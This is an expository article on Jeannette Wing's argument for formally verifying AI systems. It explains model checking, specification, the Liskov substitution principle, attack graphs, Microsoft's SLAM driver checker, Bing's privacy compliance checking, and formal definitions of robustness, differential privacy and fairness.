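# Jeannette Wing on trustworthy AI and formal guarantees of safety

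## Who Jeannette Wing is and what formal verification proves

Jeannette M. Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that people will have better grounds for trusting an AI system if someone can prove mathematically that it has the properties they care about. This kind of proof, known as formal verification, already works for parts of ordinary hardware and software, but she says researchers must extend it to cover systems that learn from data.

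Wing (2021) made this case in "Trustworthy AI", an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. By then she had worked on related problems for almost four decades. According to Columbia University's *Jeannette M. Wing*, she earned all her degrees, including her doctorate, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in 1985 and twice headed its computer science department. She ran the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds academic research, from 2007 to 2010, and was a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research from 2013 to 2017. She then moved to Columbia, where she was the first to hold the endowed Avanessians directorship of the Data Science Institute, and is now executive vice president for research. Diario Libre's *Nueva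 York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reported that New York State had made her one of two interim directors of its new AI safety research centre.

An earlier sabbatical at Microsoft, in 2002 and 2003, probably shaped Wing's argument more than any of these posts. At the time, the company's researchers were applying formal verification to device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control devices such as a printer or a disk. Faulty drivers caused a significant fraction of the Windows crashes known as "blue screens of death", and the researchers' project, SLAM, could find the faults systematically. Hardware makers had already shown that such methods worked for chips, and Wing regards SLAM as the first project to show that they worked for software on an industrial scale.

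### Testing and proof

Suppose a program adds two 64-bit whole numbers. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A tester therefore tries a sample and hopes that the program behaves the same way on the rest. Someone who verifies the program formally treats it as a mathematical object whose behaviour follows from its text by fixed rules. They can then derive the result for every pair at once, as geometers prove theorems about all triangles without measuring any.

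Wing writes the task as

M ⊨ P

Here M is the system under verification, which may be a program or an abstract description of something larger. P is the property, a precise statement about M. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Wing had defined that relation in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* in 1990. In her definition, a formal specification language has three parts: a set *Syn* of sentences, a set *Sem* of objects they may describe, and a relation *Sat* ⊆ *Syn* × *Sem* that determines which objects fit which sentences. Where the objects are programs, a program *prog* is correct with respect to a specification *spec* exactly when *Sat*(*spec*, *prog*) holds. A program is therefore correct or incorrect only relative to a specification that a person wrote.

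An attempt at proof may also turn up a counterexample, a specific case in which the property fails. For the adding program, this would be a pair of numbers that the program adds incorrectly.

### Two processes and two locks

Wing gives "deadlock free" as an example of a property, for a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks. A lock is a marker that only one process can hold at a time, and programmers use locks to keep two processes from changing the same data at once. On a bank's computer, for example, each account might have a lock. To move money from account A to account B, process 1 takes lock A, then lock B, makes the transfer and releases both. Process 2 moves money from B to A in the same way, but takes lock B first, then lock A.

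If process 1 finishes before process 2 starts, all goes well. But the computer may interleave their steps:

1. Process 1 takes lock A.
2. Process 2 takes lock B.
3. Process 1 asks for lock B and waits, because process 2 holds it.
4. Process 2 asks for lock A and waits, because process 1 holds it.

Neither process can continue and neither releases the lock it holds, so both wait forever. An automatic checker would return these four steps as a counterexample, and a programmer can see the mistake from them. A tester might run the program a million times and never see this happen, because process 2 has to take lock B in the brief interval after process 1 takes A and before process 1 tries to take B.

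The checker finds the sequence by going through every state. Each process can hold no lock, its first lock or both locks (assuming it releases both in one step), which makes nine combinations for two processes. Three cannot occur, because both processes would hold the same lock. The program can reach the other six, and only the state in which each process holds its first lock allows no next step.

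The repair is to make process 2 take lock A first as well. The program can then reach only five states:

| Process 1 holds | Process 2 holds | A step that is always possible |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | either process takes A |
| A | nothing | process 1 takes B |
| A and B | nothing | process 1 makes its transfer and releases both |
| nothing | A | process 2 takes B |
| nothing | A and B | process 2 makes its transfer and releases both |

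Every step from a row in this table leads to another row, because a process cannot take its first lock while the other holds A. Every row also has a next step, so the repaired program cannot deadlock. This is a complete proof of M ⊨ P for two processes.

A short argument proves that deadlock is impossible for any number of processes, even in a bank with two thousand of them. Any process that holds lock B took lock A first and still has it. Only one process can hold A at a time, so the process that holds A never has to wait for B and can always continue. The other processes wait only for A, so they can't block it.

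There are tools for both styles of reasoning. A model checker searches every reachable state of a finite model, as in the table, and returns a counterexample if it finds a violation. A theorem prover helps a person build a derivation from axioms by fixed rules of inference, like the argument about who holds B, and checks each step. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver looks for values that make a formula true, where the formula can involve numbers, arrays and similar objects. If an engineer gives it a formula stating that the property fails, any values it finds are a counterexample, and showing that no such values exist proves the property.

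Model checking needs the least human effort, but the number of states it must check grows rapidly as processes are added. Two processes with three positions each have nine combinations, and twenty have almost 3.5 billion. In their 1996 survey *Formal Methods*, Clarke and Wing called this "state explosion" the method's main disadvantage. They also reported that model checkers had by then handled systems with 10¹²⁰ reachable states by storing large sets of states in compressed form.

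One of the survey's cases comes from a Bell Labs design centre in Madrid, where engineers had almost finished a circuit for sending data over telecommunication links. The formal verification team offered some extra checks, though nobody expected errors. Within five hours the team had written six properties and verified five. The sixth failed because of a bug that would at least have slowed the channel and probably would have lost transmissions. Many hours of simulation had missed it. The engineers fixed it within minutes, and the team verified the corrected design. Clarke and Wing collected such cases as examples of success, so the cases show that proof can catch errors that testing misses, but not how often it does.

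### Safety, liveness and the environment

Deadlock freedom is a safety property, a kind of property Wing sums up as "nothing bad ever happens". A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every transfer which starts also finishes. The repaired bank program is free of deadlock but may still lack this liveness property. Process 1 could keep releasing both locks and immediately retaking A for its next transfer, while process 2 waits forever. Some process is always moving, so there is no deadlock, but the second customer's money never arrives. A checker can show a deadlock with a finite run, whereas this starvation appears only in an endless run, which the checker can present as a loop.

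Nothing in the text of the two processes excludes that loop. What would exclude it is an assumption about the operating system, that it serves waiting processes in turn, together with the assumption that each transfer takes a finite time. For such cases Wing adds a term:

E, M ⊨ P

E is the environment, the explicit assumptions about everything M interacts with. It might be a model of the operating system if M is a device driver, or of the machinery M steers if M is a controller.

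The bank needs E even for the safety property. Suppose someone installs a nightly audit program that takes lock B and then lock A. If process 1 takes A and the audit takes B, the system can deadlock again, even though M has not changed. The proof in the table was correct, but it relied on the unstated assumption that only processes 1 and 2 use these locks. Including that assumption in E narrows the theorem but gives whoever installs the audit program something to check it against. Wing expressed the same idea in 1990 as the implication Environment ⇒ System. The system behaves as its specification requires if the environment meets the assumptions; otherwise, it "is free to behave in any way".

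A missing assumption can also let a faulty program pass. Wing gives the example of a buffer, a queue that takes in messages at one end and hands them out at the other. Two of her rules are that whatever comes out must earlier have gone in, and that if message m comes out after message m′, then m must have gone in after m′. If senders may repeat messages, a buffer that receives the same message twice and delivers it three times breaks neither rule. Wing therefore assumes that no two incoming messages are alike, which is a requirement on the senders, not the buffer. Any message that comes out twice must have gone in twice, by the ordering rule. The assumption excludes that, so a buffer that duplicates messages fails the specification.

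Wing first applies the formula to AI without changing this setup. M is a whole self-driving car, E consists of traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings, and P is a property of the car, such as safety. The difficulty is the car's computer vision system, whose working parts no programmer wrote.

### Models that come out of training

That component is a machine-learned model, a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a computer has set by training on data. In the most common kind, the neural network, engineers choose a layout of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers known as weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

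output = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

At the start the weights are random and the network's answers are worthless. The engineers then supply examples with the right answers attached, say photographs of road signs with their names. A training program computes the loss L, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and works out for each weight which small change would reduce it. It makes that change,

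w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size, and repeats the procedure over the examples many times. People write the training program and choose the layout and the data. The weights, of which there may be millions or billions, come out of the procedure, and they are what makes the network recognise a stop sign.

Wing describes the trained model, M, "crudely", as a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. This fits the formula for a single unit, which amounts to "if the sum is positive, pass it on, else pass on zero". Her description of the weights, the numbers on a network's connections, as probabilities is harder to defend. Weights can usually be negative or larger than 1, and a trained network of the usual kind normally gives the same output for the same input. Probability enters through the inputs, which arrive more or less at random, and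 through outputs that people interpret as degrees of confidence. In *Trustworthy AI*, a lecture whose attendees published notes, Wing (2025) said that M also differs from ordinary programs in that people cannot read its code and it is a function over real numbers instead of separate, countable states.

The unreadable code makes a verifier's job much harder. The repaired bank program is correct because everyone takes A before B, and its short proof consists of little more than that reason. Nobody put a comparable reason into the vision system, and if training produced one, it is somewhere among the weights. The property to be proved is also hard to specify. "Never deadlocks" has an exact meaning in terms of states, but nobody has an exact definition of a stop sign in terms of pixels. Engineers can state narrower properties, such as that no sufficiently small change to the pixels of a given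 photograph alters the network's answer, but proving this would not show that the original answer was right. For such models, Wing proposes also writing down assumptions D about the data and proving D, M ⊨ P.

Wing described the limits of proof in a 1990 article, long before neural networks entered the argument. Users of formal methods have to translate a customer's informal wishes into a specification and the real world into an abstract model, and no proof can certify either translation. The wishes may be confused from the start. In a project at AT&T that Clarke and Wing describe, a team put 145 requirements for telephone software into logical form between 1989 and 1992, and found that about 55 per cent of the original design requirements were logically inconsistent. The model of the world also leaves things out. A specification may assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, which no computer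 can fully carry out, and Wing thought it impossible to model human error, lightning or earthquakes formally.

Even a flawless translation covers only the requirements it includes. A bank program that never takes a lock is deadlock free, even though it moves no money. The repaired program is still deadlock free if it transfers the wrong amount, because P does not cover amounts. Wing concedes that some things people want from AI, such as transparency and ethical conduct, may never have a formal definition, and that verification "will be limited to what can be formalized". For these, she looks to law, policy and social norms to provide a setting in which people can ask a narrower question that has a formal answer.

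## 1983 to 2018: specifying programs, attacks and privacy rules

For most of the 35 years before she turned to AI, Wing worked to widen the range of things people can formalize. She started with small pieces of programs, whose intended behavior is already close to mathematics. Later she and her co-authors specified computer networks under attack and the privacy policy of a search engine.

### Specifications in two tiers

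In her MIT doctoral thesis, *A Two-Tiered Approach to Specifying Programs*, Wing (1983) started from the complaint that formal specifications were hard to write and had brought too little benefit for the effort. The need for precision intimidated programmers. Researchers mostly published small examples, such as "the ubiquitous stack", which did little to persuade anyone that the method would work on large software. Someone who had written a specification also had few ways to find out whether it was good.

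Her remedy was to write each specification in two tiers. The lower tier describes the mathematical ideas behind a program and does not depend on any programming language. The upper tier describes what the program does to the computer's memory, how it handles errors and what limits the machine imposes. For arithmetic, the lower tier would describe whole numbers with no upper limit, and the upper tier would define what happens when a sum is too big for a 64-bit machine to store. Specifiers do most of the hard thinking in the lower tier, and Wing expected them to reuse the result for many programs.

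Wing took the lower-tier language in her thesis from Larch, a project of her supervisor John Guttag and his collaborator Jim Horning. For the upper tier, she designed a language to go with CLU, a programming language from Barbara Liskov's group at MIT. Larch became a family of languages with the same two tiers, using one shared language for the lower tier and a separate "interface language" for each programming language.

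In her 1990 introduction to formal methods, Wing used Larch to specify a table that stores values under keys, much as a phone list stores numbers under names. The lower tier has a symbol for the empty table and writes add(s, k, v) for the table s with value v added under key k. Equations fix what it means to find or remove an entry:

find(add(s, k, v), k₁) = v if k = k₁, otherwise find(s, k₁)

rem(add(s, k, v), k₁) = s if k = k₁, otherwise add(rem(s, k₁), k, v)

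The upper tier describes the operations a programmer can call. Insert, for example, requires that k is not yet in the table s, may modify only s, and ensures that the new table s′ equals add(s, k, v).

Suppose someone adds Ann with the number 12 and then Bob with 34. The first equation skips Bob's entry and gives 12 as Ann's number, so a reader can work out the result without writing a program. The equations also show why insert needs its requirement. Without it, someone could add Ann again with the number 99. Find would then return 99, but removing Ann would restore the earlier table, and her old number, 12, would reappear. Wing recommends looking for such consequences, because a surprising theorem may mean that the specification is wrong.

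Wing describes a specification as a contract between the people who want a program, those who specify it and those who write it. Mathematically, it defines the set of all programs that satisfy it. A specification that could define more than one such set is ambiguous, which is why Wing does not count any language that incorporates English as formal. If no program satisfies it, the specification is inconsistent, as AT&T's contradictory telephone requirements were.

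A specification can also be too restrictive. If it describes a collection of distinct items but also records the order in which they arrived, it rules out storage methods that discard the order, even though no user could tell the difference. Wing calls this "implementation bias" and wants specifiers to state what a program does but not how. This advice is unavoidable for neural networks such as vision systems, where any useful specification has to describe behaviour because nobody knows what the individual weights should be.

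By 1990 people had formally specified microprocessors, distributed databases and the cores of operating systems, but Wing did not think the methods were ready for most large systems. She listed reliability, safety, speed and human factors among the things researchers still had to learn to specify. She also thought writing a formal specification often did more good than the finished document, a view she had already expressed in her thesis.

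### When one component replaces another

Large programs change constantly, and a proof about a program is worth little if it fails whenever someone replaces a part. In 1994 Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, worked out when a replacement is safe. Their setting was object-oriented programming, in which each object belongs to a type and offers a set of operations. A programmer may write code for objects of type T and later run it on objects of a more specialised type S, a subtype. Liskov and Wing required the following:

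If φ(x) is provable for objects x of type T, then φ(y) must be true for objects y of type S.

Compilers already checked that the subtype had the right operations, with the right kinds of input and output, but this check is too weak. A stack returns the most recent item first and a queue returns the oldest, but both may have a "put" operation that adds a number and a "get" operation that removes one. A program that puts in 1 and then 2 will get 2 from a stack and 1 from a queue. If the program was written for a stack but is given a queue, it gets the wrong number, and the compiler reports no error.

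Liskov and Wing's main example concerns a stack that someone uses where a program expects a bag. A bag holds a limited number of items, and its "get" may return any of them. To compare the two types, they define a function A that turns a stack into a bag by forgetting the order:

A([3, 5, 7], limit 4) = ({3, 5, 7}, bound 4)

Each stack operation then has to pass two tests. It must work in every situation in which the bag's version would work, and whatever it does must be something that the bag's version could have done. If "pre" is what an operation requires beforehand and "post" is what it guarantees afterwards, the tests are

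pre_bag(A(s)) ⇒ pre_stack(s)

post_stack(s, s′) ⇒ post_bag(A(s), A(s′))

A bag accepts a new item if it holds fewer items than its limit. Because A preserves both the number of items and the limit, the stack must have room whenever the bag does. Removing an item from the stack above returns 7 and leaves [3, 5], which A turns into {3, 5}. Removing an item from the bag could have the same result, since a bag may return any of its items. The argument works for every stack, because the last item is always one of the items in the corresponding bag.

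A bag cannot stand in for a stack, because it might return 3 where a program that expects a stack relies on getting 7. Like a stack, a queue can stand in for a bag, but it cannot stand in for a stack.

Operations that only the subtype has must be handled separately. The stack in the example can also replace its top item, which a bag cannot do. Earlier definitions mostly ignored such operations because a program written for bags would never call them. But Liskov and Wing were interested in databases where several people share objects. One user may think an object is a bag while another knows it is a stack and calls the extra operation. Liskov and Wing therefore attached to each type a constraint on its history, in this case that the bag's size limit never changes. Replacing the top item obeys that constraint. An operation that raised the limit would break it, and the first user's reasoning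 would fail even though their own program had no error.

The rule has some unexpected consequences. For instance, 32-bit integers can't be a subtype of 64-bit integers, because some calculations that succeed with 64 bits fail with 32. Programmers now know the rule as the Liskov substitution principle.

In her 2021 article, Wing asked a related question about AI systems, namely when a property verified for one component carries over to the whole system. If an engineer replaces a car's vision model with a retrained version, the new model accepts the same images and produces the same kinds of label, so it passes the kind of check a compiler makes. But a proof about the car still holds only if the new model meets every assumption about the old one that the proof relied on. The 1994 rule defines what the engineer must show, but applying it requires a specification of the component's behaviour,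 which vision models usually lack. The rule also covers only safety properties, so it would not guarantee that the car reaches its destination.

### Attackers as part of the model

In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing treated an intruder's attack as the violation of a safety property, which let them use existing model checkers to look for attacks. Sheyner, Haines, Jha, Lippmann and Wing described the method in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), which Longstaff and Wing reprinted for the US Air Force in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004).

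An attack graph is a diagram of every sequence of steps an intruder could take to reach a goal, such as control of a particular computer. Specialists who test an organisation's defences by simulating attacks used to draw these graphs by hand, which was tedious and error-prone. The researchers considered it impractical for graphs of more than about a hundred nodes.

In their version, M is the network. A state of M records which machines can connect to each other, which weaknesses they have and how much control the intruder has gained over each. Every possible attack step is a rule with preconditions and effects, so that one step may create the conditions for another. P is the property that the intruder never reaches the goal:

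AG(¬unsafe)

AG means "in every state, along every possible sequence of steps". An ordinary model checker stops at the first counterexample, which here is a single successful attack. The researchers changed the checker to collect every reachable state from which the intruder can still succeed, and the steps between them. They proved that the resulting graph contains every attack possible in the model and only states that are part of one.

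Their test case had two machines behind a firewall, a system that raises an alarm when it detects an intrusion, and four kinds of attack step. The model needed 91 bits to describe a state, which allows 2⁹¹ combinations, but only 101 were reachable, and the tool finished in about five seconds. With two more machines and four more kinds of attack step, there were 6,190 reachable states and the tool took two hours. Model checking took five minutes of that. The rest was spent on the team's own procedure for building the graph, which they were still trying to speed up.

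A defender can use the graph to decide what to fix. In the small network, three of the four kinds of step were essential to the intruder's success, so preventing any one of those three would protect the database. The researchers proved that finding the smallest set of steps to prevent is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They therefore proposed a faster procedure, which adds steps to the set until the intruder can no longer succeed. They describe the result as minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough, but the procedure does not guarantee this because it never removes a step that turns out to be unnecessary.

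The team also assumed a chance of detection for each kind of step and calculated the probability that an intruder who always took the best route would reach the goal unnoticed. It was 0.2, because the alarm system monitored only one step on that route and would catch it 80 per cent of the time. Monitoring the link between the two machines as well would reduce the probability to 0.025, while a sensor on the database machine would reduce it only to 0.16. The researchers chose the detection rates arbitrarily, so these figures are illustrations rather than measurements. The method gives a probability, whereas the earlier proofs gave a yes or no, and Wing later argued that AI systems call for probabilistic reasoning throughout.

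The graph includes every attack that can be built from the steps someone has described, but not attacks that use an unknown weakness. The checker may still find an unexpected combination of known weaknesses. The researchers hoped to build a library of attack descriptions that would grow faster than the number of known attacks. The problem is worse for image classifiers, because nobody can list all the ways a person might deface a road sign.

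### Microsoft's memo and its driver checker

Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo called "Trustworthy Computing" on 15 January 2002, and Wing began her sabbatical at the company's research division that year. According to Wing, the memo showed employees, customers, shareholders and the rest of the industry that trustworthy products mattered. It referred to an internal white paper that named four pillars of trustworthy computing: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. She saw the idea spread through the company, and served on its academic advisory board for trustworthy computing from 2003 to 2007 and from 2010 to 2012. Between those terms, she promoted research under the same name at the National Science Foundation. She used the properties that this research came to cover as the starting point for her list of what an AI system needs.

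SLAM, the driver-checking project, gave engineers a partial check on whether a given driver was reliable, which a memo making reliability a priority could not provide. With the driver as M and the operating system as E, SLAM checked whether drivers followed rules for using the operating system's functions, such as not taking a lock they already hold.

A driver may have tens of thousands of lines, far too many for a checker to explore with all possible values of all variables. SLAM therefore began with a drastically simplified program and added detail only where it needed to. Suppose a driver repeats these steps:

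1. If a request is waiting, take the lock.
2. Do some work that does not affect whether a request is waiting.
3. If a request is waiting, release the lock.

The simplified program tracks only whether the driver holds the lock. It omits the conditions, so each "if" can go either way. The checker finds a path that takes the lock in step 1, skips the release in step 3 and then takes the lock again. SLAM checks this path against the real code and finds that it is impossible, because a request cannot be waiting in step 1 and absent in step 3. It adds the fact "a request is waiting" to the simplified program, searches again and finds no violation. If the path had been possible in the real code, SLAM would have reported it as a bug.

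This technique is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and Wing cites it as an inspiration for her idea of improving assumptions about data step by step. Its success with drivers is much weaker evidence that anyone can verify a neural network. The lock rule fits into a sentence and involves two states, held and not held, whereas pedestrians and stop signs have no comparable definition. The rule also applies to a great many drivers, which spreads the effort of writing it down, much as Wing had hoped to do with the lower tier of Larch.

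The code also differs. Most of a driver's code has nothing to do with the lock, so SLAM could omit it and, when more detail was needed, use conditions that a programmer had written. In a neural network, a large share of the weights may affect any given output, so there is less to omit, and there are no programmer-written conditions to show which details to restore.

The choice of a modest property does transfer to AI. Microsoft's researchers chose rules that were easy to state and whose violation could crash the whole machine, rather than trying to prove that drivers worked, and this was enough to make the tool useful. Someone who wants to verify an AI system could look for similar properties, but the proof would leave most of the system's behaviour unverified.

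### Privacy rules for a search engine

Unlike locks and privileges, which are already technical notions, a company's privacy policy is a text that lawyers write for the public. Checking that thousands of programs comply with it normally requires manual reviews and audits. In 2014 Shayak Sen, Wing and four colleagues described an automatic alternative in *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*. One of the colleagues, Sriram Rajamani, had worked on SLAM. Their system checked the programs that processed user data for Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

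Its policy language, Legalease, consists of clauses that allow or deny a use of data, with exceptions nested inside them, as in many legal texts. A simplified example might be:

DENY the use of IP addresses for advertising, EXCEPT ALLOW truncated IP addresses

An IP address is the number that identifies a device on the internet, and truncating it removes the digits that single out one device or household. To apply such a clause, a checker has to identify which of the company's data are IP addresses, but programmers rarely name things consistently. The same information may be in a column called "ClientIP" in one table and "addr2" in another. The second part of the system, Grok, assigned each column a type from the policy language and tracked how programs passed the data on. If one program copies "ClientIP" into a new table and a second program reads that table to select advertisements, that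 use of the data violates the clause.

Checking a policy thus meant analyzing a graph, as checking for attacks had. M is the map of programs and data flows, P is the policy, and a counterexample is a route by which data reach a forbidden use. A small team set the system up, and it ran every day on millions of lines of code that several thousand developers kept changing. This is good evidence that a formal policy check can keep up with a large company's software, although we can't tell from daily operation alone how many violations the check missed.

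The weak point is the labelling, much of which Grok did automatically because there were too many columns to label by hand. If "addr2" is wrongly labelled "postal address", the checker will let advertising programs read it, even if it tracks the data correctly. A program might also use IP addresses to work out which town people live in and store the result in a new column. Whether advertisers may use that column depends on whether the policy covers inferred locations and whether the column is labelled correctly.

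Machine learning makes this harder, because a trained model can absorb information from millions of records without containing a column to label. Wing's later data assumptions, D, also differ from Grok's labels, which record what kind of information a column holds. D has to describe which values are likely to occur, including in data that nobody has collected yet.

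## 2019 to 2021: the properties an AI system would need to earn trust

When Wing turned to AI in general, she began by listing the properties people should want from an AI system and asking which of these anyone could define mathematically. She had no existing text to start from, whereas Microsoft's lawyers had written a privacy policy before anyone built a checker for it.

### From a symposium to an article

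Wing settled on the list over several years. In the 2018 talk *Data for Good (or Scary AI and Other Dangers of Big Data)*, Wing used the acronym FATES, for fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics, safety and security. By September 2019, Wing was presenting four properties from trustworthy computing and five more for AI to an audience of formal methods researchers.

Five weeks later she opened a three-day Columbia symposium sponsored by the bank Capital One. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Trustworthy AI Symposium* (2019), the aim was to bring together researchers in trustworthy computing, researchers in AI, and people who used AI in their work. Two of the speakers had worked with Wing before, Somesh Jha on attack graphs and Sriram Rajamani on the Bing privacy checker. Others worked on fairness, attacks on neural networks, or law.

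Wing released a first version of "Trustworthy AI" in February 2020, and *Communications of the ACM* published the final one in October 2021. She wanted to persuade computer scientists to take up a long-term research programme, so the article contains many more questions than results. The main argument barely changed between the two versions, but she said more about the limits of her approach in the second.

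Both versions start from four failures. Graffiti on a stop sign caused an image classifier to misclassify it. Added noise caused another classifier to label a benign skin lesion malignant. Risk assessment tools in US courts were biased against black defendants, and corporate recruiting tools were biased against women. The stop sign error is undisputed, but whether a risk score is biased depends on the definition of bias, and the company behind the best-known court tool denied that it was biased.

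### Thirteen properties

Wing takes six properties from trustworthy computing and adds seven for AI:

| Property | Question | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the system do the right thing? | trustworthy computing |
| Safety | Does it do no harm? | trustworthy computing |
| Security | How vulnerable is it to attack? | trustworthy computing |
| Privacy | Does it protect people's identity and data? | trustworthy computing |
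| Availability | Is it running when someone needs it? | trustworthy computing |
| Usability | Can people use it easily? | trustworthy computing |
| Accuracy | How well does it do on new data, compared with the data used to train and test it? | added for AI |
| Robustness | How much does the outcome change if the input changes? | added for AI |
| Fairness | Are the outcomes unbiased? | added for AI |
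| Accountability | Who or what is responsible for the outcome? | added for AI |
| Transparency | Can an outsider see how the system produced the outcome? | added for AI |
| Interpretability or explainability | Can someone justify the outcome in terms that a user understands? | added for AI |
| Ethics | Did people collect the data ethically, and will they use the outcome ethically? | added for AI |

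She leaves the list open to properties not yet identified, and notes that the existing ones overlap. Misreading the altered stop sign is a failure of robustness. It is also a failure of security if someone altered the sign on purpose, and of safety if a car then drives through the junction. The properties can also conflict. Wing writes that machine learning researchers treat accuracy as the gold standard, but people might accept a less accurate model if it is fairer.

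Wing describes most of the properties on this list only with the question in the table. For a few, she refers readers to definitions by other researchers that were precise enough to serve as P in a proof.

### Robustness to bounded changes

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found no consensus on what it means for a network to be robust against attack, and proposed a general definition. An attacker starts from an input x, such as a photograph, and looks for an altered input x′. The attack succeeds if x′ is an input the attacker is allowed to use, if it is close enough to x, and if it changes the model's behaviour in the way the attacker wants. In the version that most concerns verifiers, the model M is robust at x if

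M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ α

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and α is the greatest distance allowed.

Suppose a toy classifier takes two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, calculates 3x₁ − 2x₂, and answers "stop sign" if the result is positive. For the picture (0.5, 0.6) the result is 0.3. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most α, the worst attack darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by α each, which lowers the result by 5α. The answer therefore cannot change while α is below 0.06, which proves the property for infinitely many pictures at once. With α = 0.1 the property fails, and (0.4, 0.7) is a counterexample, because 1.2 − 1.4 is negative. The worst case is much harder to find in a network with many layers, though tools for finding or bounding it have existed since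 2017.

The result covers only one picture and its close neighbours, so it would not cover the graffiti, which changes some pixels a great deal. Counting the changed pixels would suit graffiti better, but a slightly darker photograph would then count as a drastic alteration. Wing would rather prove robustness to changes that are meaningful for the task, such as rotating or darkening an image. Someone still has to decide which changes should not matter. She points out that a program that looks for cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but one that inspects new cars in a factory should not.

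### Differential privacy

Wing's example of a formal privacy property comes from a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues. It applies to a procedure K that takes in data about people and makes some random choices. K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[K(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(X′) ∈ S]

If ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, and any given result is almost equally likely whatever that person's record contains.

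A survey can achieve this with coins. Suppose it asks people whether they have taken drugs. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have taken drugs then say yes with probability 3/4, and people who haven't with probability 1/4. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" doesn't prove that the person has taken drugs, but the survey can still estimate how many people have. If 40 per cent say yes, then about 30 per cent have taken drugs, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4.

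For an AI system, K is usually the training program, and its output is the trained model. Differential privacy therefore fits Wing's formula awkwardly if M is the model itself, because the guarantee is about how the weights were produced. A verifier cannot establish it from the finished weights alone.

The definition also doesn't specify how small ε must be. With ε = 20, e^ε is about 485 million, so a procedure could satisfy the formula and protect almost nobody. NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as "relatively mature" and says large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it. But it considers the lack of standards an obstacle, because a vendor may promise, for instance, that nobody can ever be re-identified. In March 2025 NIST published final guidelines to help organisations evaluate such promises.

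### A conflict between two kinds of fairness

Fairness has too many definitions. One of them, demographic parity, requires a system to accept the same proportion of each group. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020), which Wing co-wrote, measures departures from parity by the largest difference in acceptance rates between any two groups. If a recruiting tool invites 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women to interview, the gap is 0.1.

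Demographic parity makes less sense for a tool that predicts crime. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets it aside for that purpose and considers, among others, a criterion called error rate balance:

Pr(high risk | does not reoffend, group 1) = Pr(high risk | does not reoffend, group 2)

Pr(low risk | reoffends, group 1) = Pr(low risk | reoffends, group 2)

People who will not reoffend should have the same chance of a wrong "high risk" label in every group, and people who will reoffend should have the same chance of a wrong "low risk" label in every group.

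The news organisation ProPublica had applied this standard to COMPAS, a risk assessment tool from the company Northpointe. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe replied that COMPAS met a different criterion, predictive parity, meaning that about the same proportion of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova checked both claims using data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both correct.

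She also showed why. Four quantities describe how a tool performs on a group:

- p, the base rate, is the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of people who do not reoffend but are labelled high risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of people who reoffend but are labelled low risk.

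They are connected by simple counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

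| | Group 1 (p = 0.5) | Group 2 (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to receive one in group 1 as in group 2. If the label adds ten months to a sentence, these people serve an average of two extra months in group 1 and half an extra month in group 2.

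An engineer could change the tool so that its false positive and false negative rates are both 20 per cent in each group. In group 2 it would then label 160 people high risk correctly and 160 wrongly, so a high-risk label would be right half the time there and 80 per cent of the time in group 1. A tool can satisfy both criteria only if the groups have equal base rates or it never wrongly labels anyone high risk.

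In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. By the formula, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, even if PPV and FNR were the same for both groups. The court tool in Wing's opening example is therefore biased by ProPublica's criterion but not by Northpointe's. Wing knew of this conflict, and her slides from September 2019 put the two criteria side by side.

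A verifier can calculate all these rates exactly for a given set of records and prove whether the tool meets a chosen criterion on them. The formula also shows that if base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot meet a court's demand for both predictive parity and error rate balance, however well it is engineered.

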